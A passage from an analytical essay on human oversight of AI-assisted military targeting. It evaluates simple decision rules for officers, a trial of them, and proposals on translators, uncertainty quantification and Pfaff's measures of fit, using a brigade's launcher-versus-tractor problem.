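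This is a randomised trial with real officers, which is rare in this field, but its results are limited. It found no difference in accuracy, though with 58 people it could have missed one. The reduction in mental demand was only just statistically significant, and the other three measures of workload, including time pressure, showed no difference, nor did the overall score. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it did not show whether the learning lasted. The trial measured accuracy as agreement with six instructors, who might all be wrong about the same things.

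The bigger problem for an overseer is that the rule allows only two answers to the question about civilians, so it cannot distinguish a launch that endangers two farm workers from one that endangers fifty. Two answers may be enough to decide how a platoon should take a junction, but not to judge proportionality. Banks and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to train people to ignore most of the information they have, and they expect such rules to supplement the existing process.

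### What a rule loses when the situation is new

A good rule depends on some fact about the place where its designers developed it. The checkpoint tree relies on insurgents sending one attacker per car. If they learned of the rule, they could send two, and soldiers following the tree would let them through at the first question. Keller and Katsikopoulos recognise this and say that designers can change the tree when new data arrive, but those data would come from another attack.

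NATO's five steps came from peacekeeping, where soldiers could see that a crowd was throwing stones and needed to calm it down. The steps were already a poor fit for Afghan roads, where soldiers had to find out whether there was a threat at all, because they didn't cover how to do that.

The brigade could easily make the same mistake. A rule such as "launch only after dark, when tractors are in their sheds" might work well for most of the year. But at harvest, farmers may work through the night by their headlights, and following the rule would then mean launching while tractors are in the fields. An officer who knew only the rule would approve the launch because it was dark, while one who knew the reason for it might ask whether the tractors really were in their sheds.

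Banks and colleagues say that their decision rule fits only the kind of mission they built it for, and that an army would need other rules for other missions. Having more rules would not completely solve the problem, because someone would still have to recognise which kind of mission they were facing. Junior officers find that hard, and the rule was meant to spare them that difficulty.

Simple rules are most useful to an overseer as reasons to refuse. A rule such as "Do not launch where nobody has tested the software on the local vehicles" can also be wrong, and would sometimes leave an enemy launcher free to fire. But it becomes stricter in new places, because nobody has run tests there. A rule that permits launches goes on permitting them after the facts behind it have changed. The brigade could list those facts on the order, such as the month, the place and the enemy's usual behaviour,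 and require the commander to decide again when one of them no longer holds. No researcher appears to have tested either kind of rule on a launch.

### Proposals that nobody has tried

Several military writers propose changing the organisation around the overseer. Their ideas are plausible, but none seems to have been tested in a published trial.

The "application translators" that Eichler and Thompson proposed in War on the Rocks would answer technical questions, teach their units about probability, and tell developers what the software gets wrong. They would also give soldiers basic classes in statistics and psychology. Eichler and Thompson compare them to the performance coaches at hedge funds, who meet with portfolio managers during winning and losing streaks to look for biases. The evidence on courses suggests that the soldiers' classes should use counts and be repeated every few months.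 Having a translator present at the launch avoids the problem of soldiers forgetting what they learned, but requires a trained officer in every unit.

*Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2023 article by Reed, an American air force major, proposes a technical standard under which every piece of information in a military system would carry a figure for its uncertainty. Software would combine these figures as the information moved up to the commander. For a possible target on a drone's video, for instance, it would combine the uncertainty about the sensor, the video link and the intelligence that told the operator where to look. Commanders could then set in advance how much certainty each kind of action requires. In Reed's example, a catalogue of objects in space, a match with more than 95 percent certainty would be entered automatically, and one between 75 and 95 percent would need a second source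 or a human check.

If three inputs are each 95 percent certain and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 86 percent. A commander would probably not work that out unaided, so the standard could help. It would help much less if two of the inputs came from the same out-of-date image, because the software might treat one mistake as two independent confirmations. The figures also have to be calibrated before anyone combines them. Any threshold for an attack would still imply a ratio of harm to benefit, but Reed would let commanders and senior leaders set the threshold, which at least makes clear who chose the ratio.

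Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that reliability is the wrong standard for much of what military software now does. If a program identifies a vehicle as a tank, someone can later check whether it was one. A program that recommends a plan is harder to score, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a coincidence. Pfaff would instead judge how well the people and the software together fit their surroundings, by whether they present the relevant facts clearly, come up with plausible explanations, and correct themselves when things change. Commanders and staffs would repeat this assessment in every round of decisions.

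The older standard still works for the munition's choice between launchers and tractors, because each vehicle is one or the other. Pfaff's ideas apply better to the staff's guess about where the launchers will move next, or to how badly the army needs the supply road. Measures of fit might also show that a headquarters has become too small to notice its own errors. Pfaff cites a report that one American corps now plans its fires with 20 people, far fewer than the same work took during the Iraq war.

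The proposed standard of trust is less convincing for a weapon. Pfaff compares it to the way animals trust their senses, and remarks that a predator needs to catch only enough prey to survive. But the brigade could destroy enough launchers to keep its road open and still kill far too many farmers, so any trial of these measures would have to count wrongful strikes as well as successful ones.
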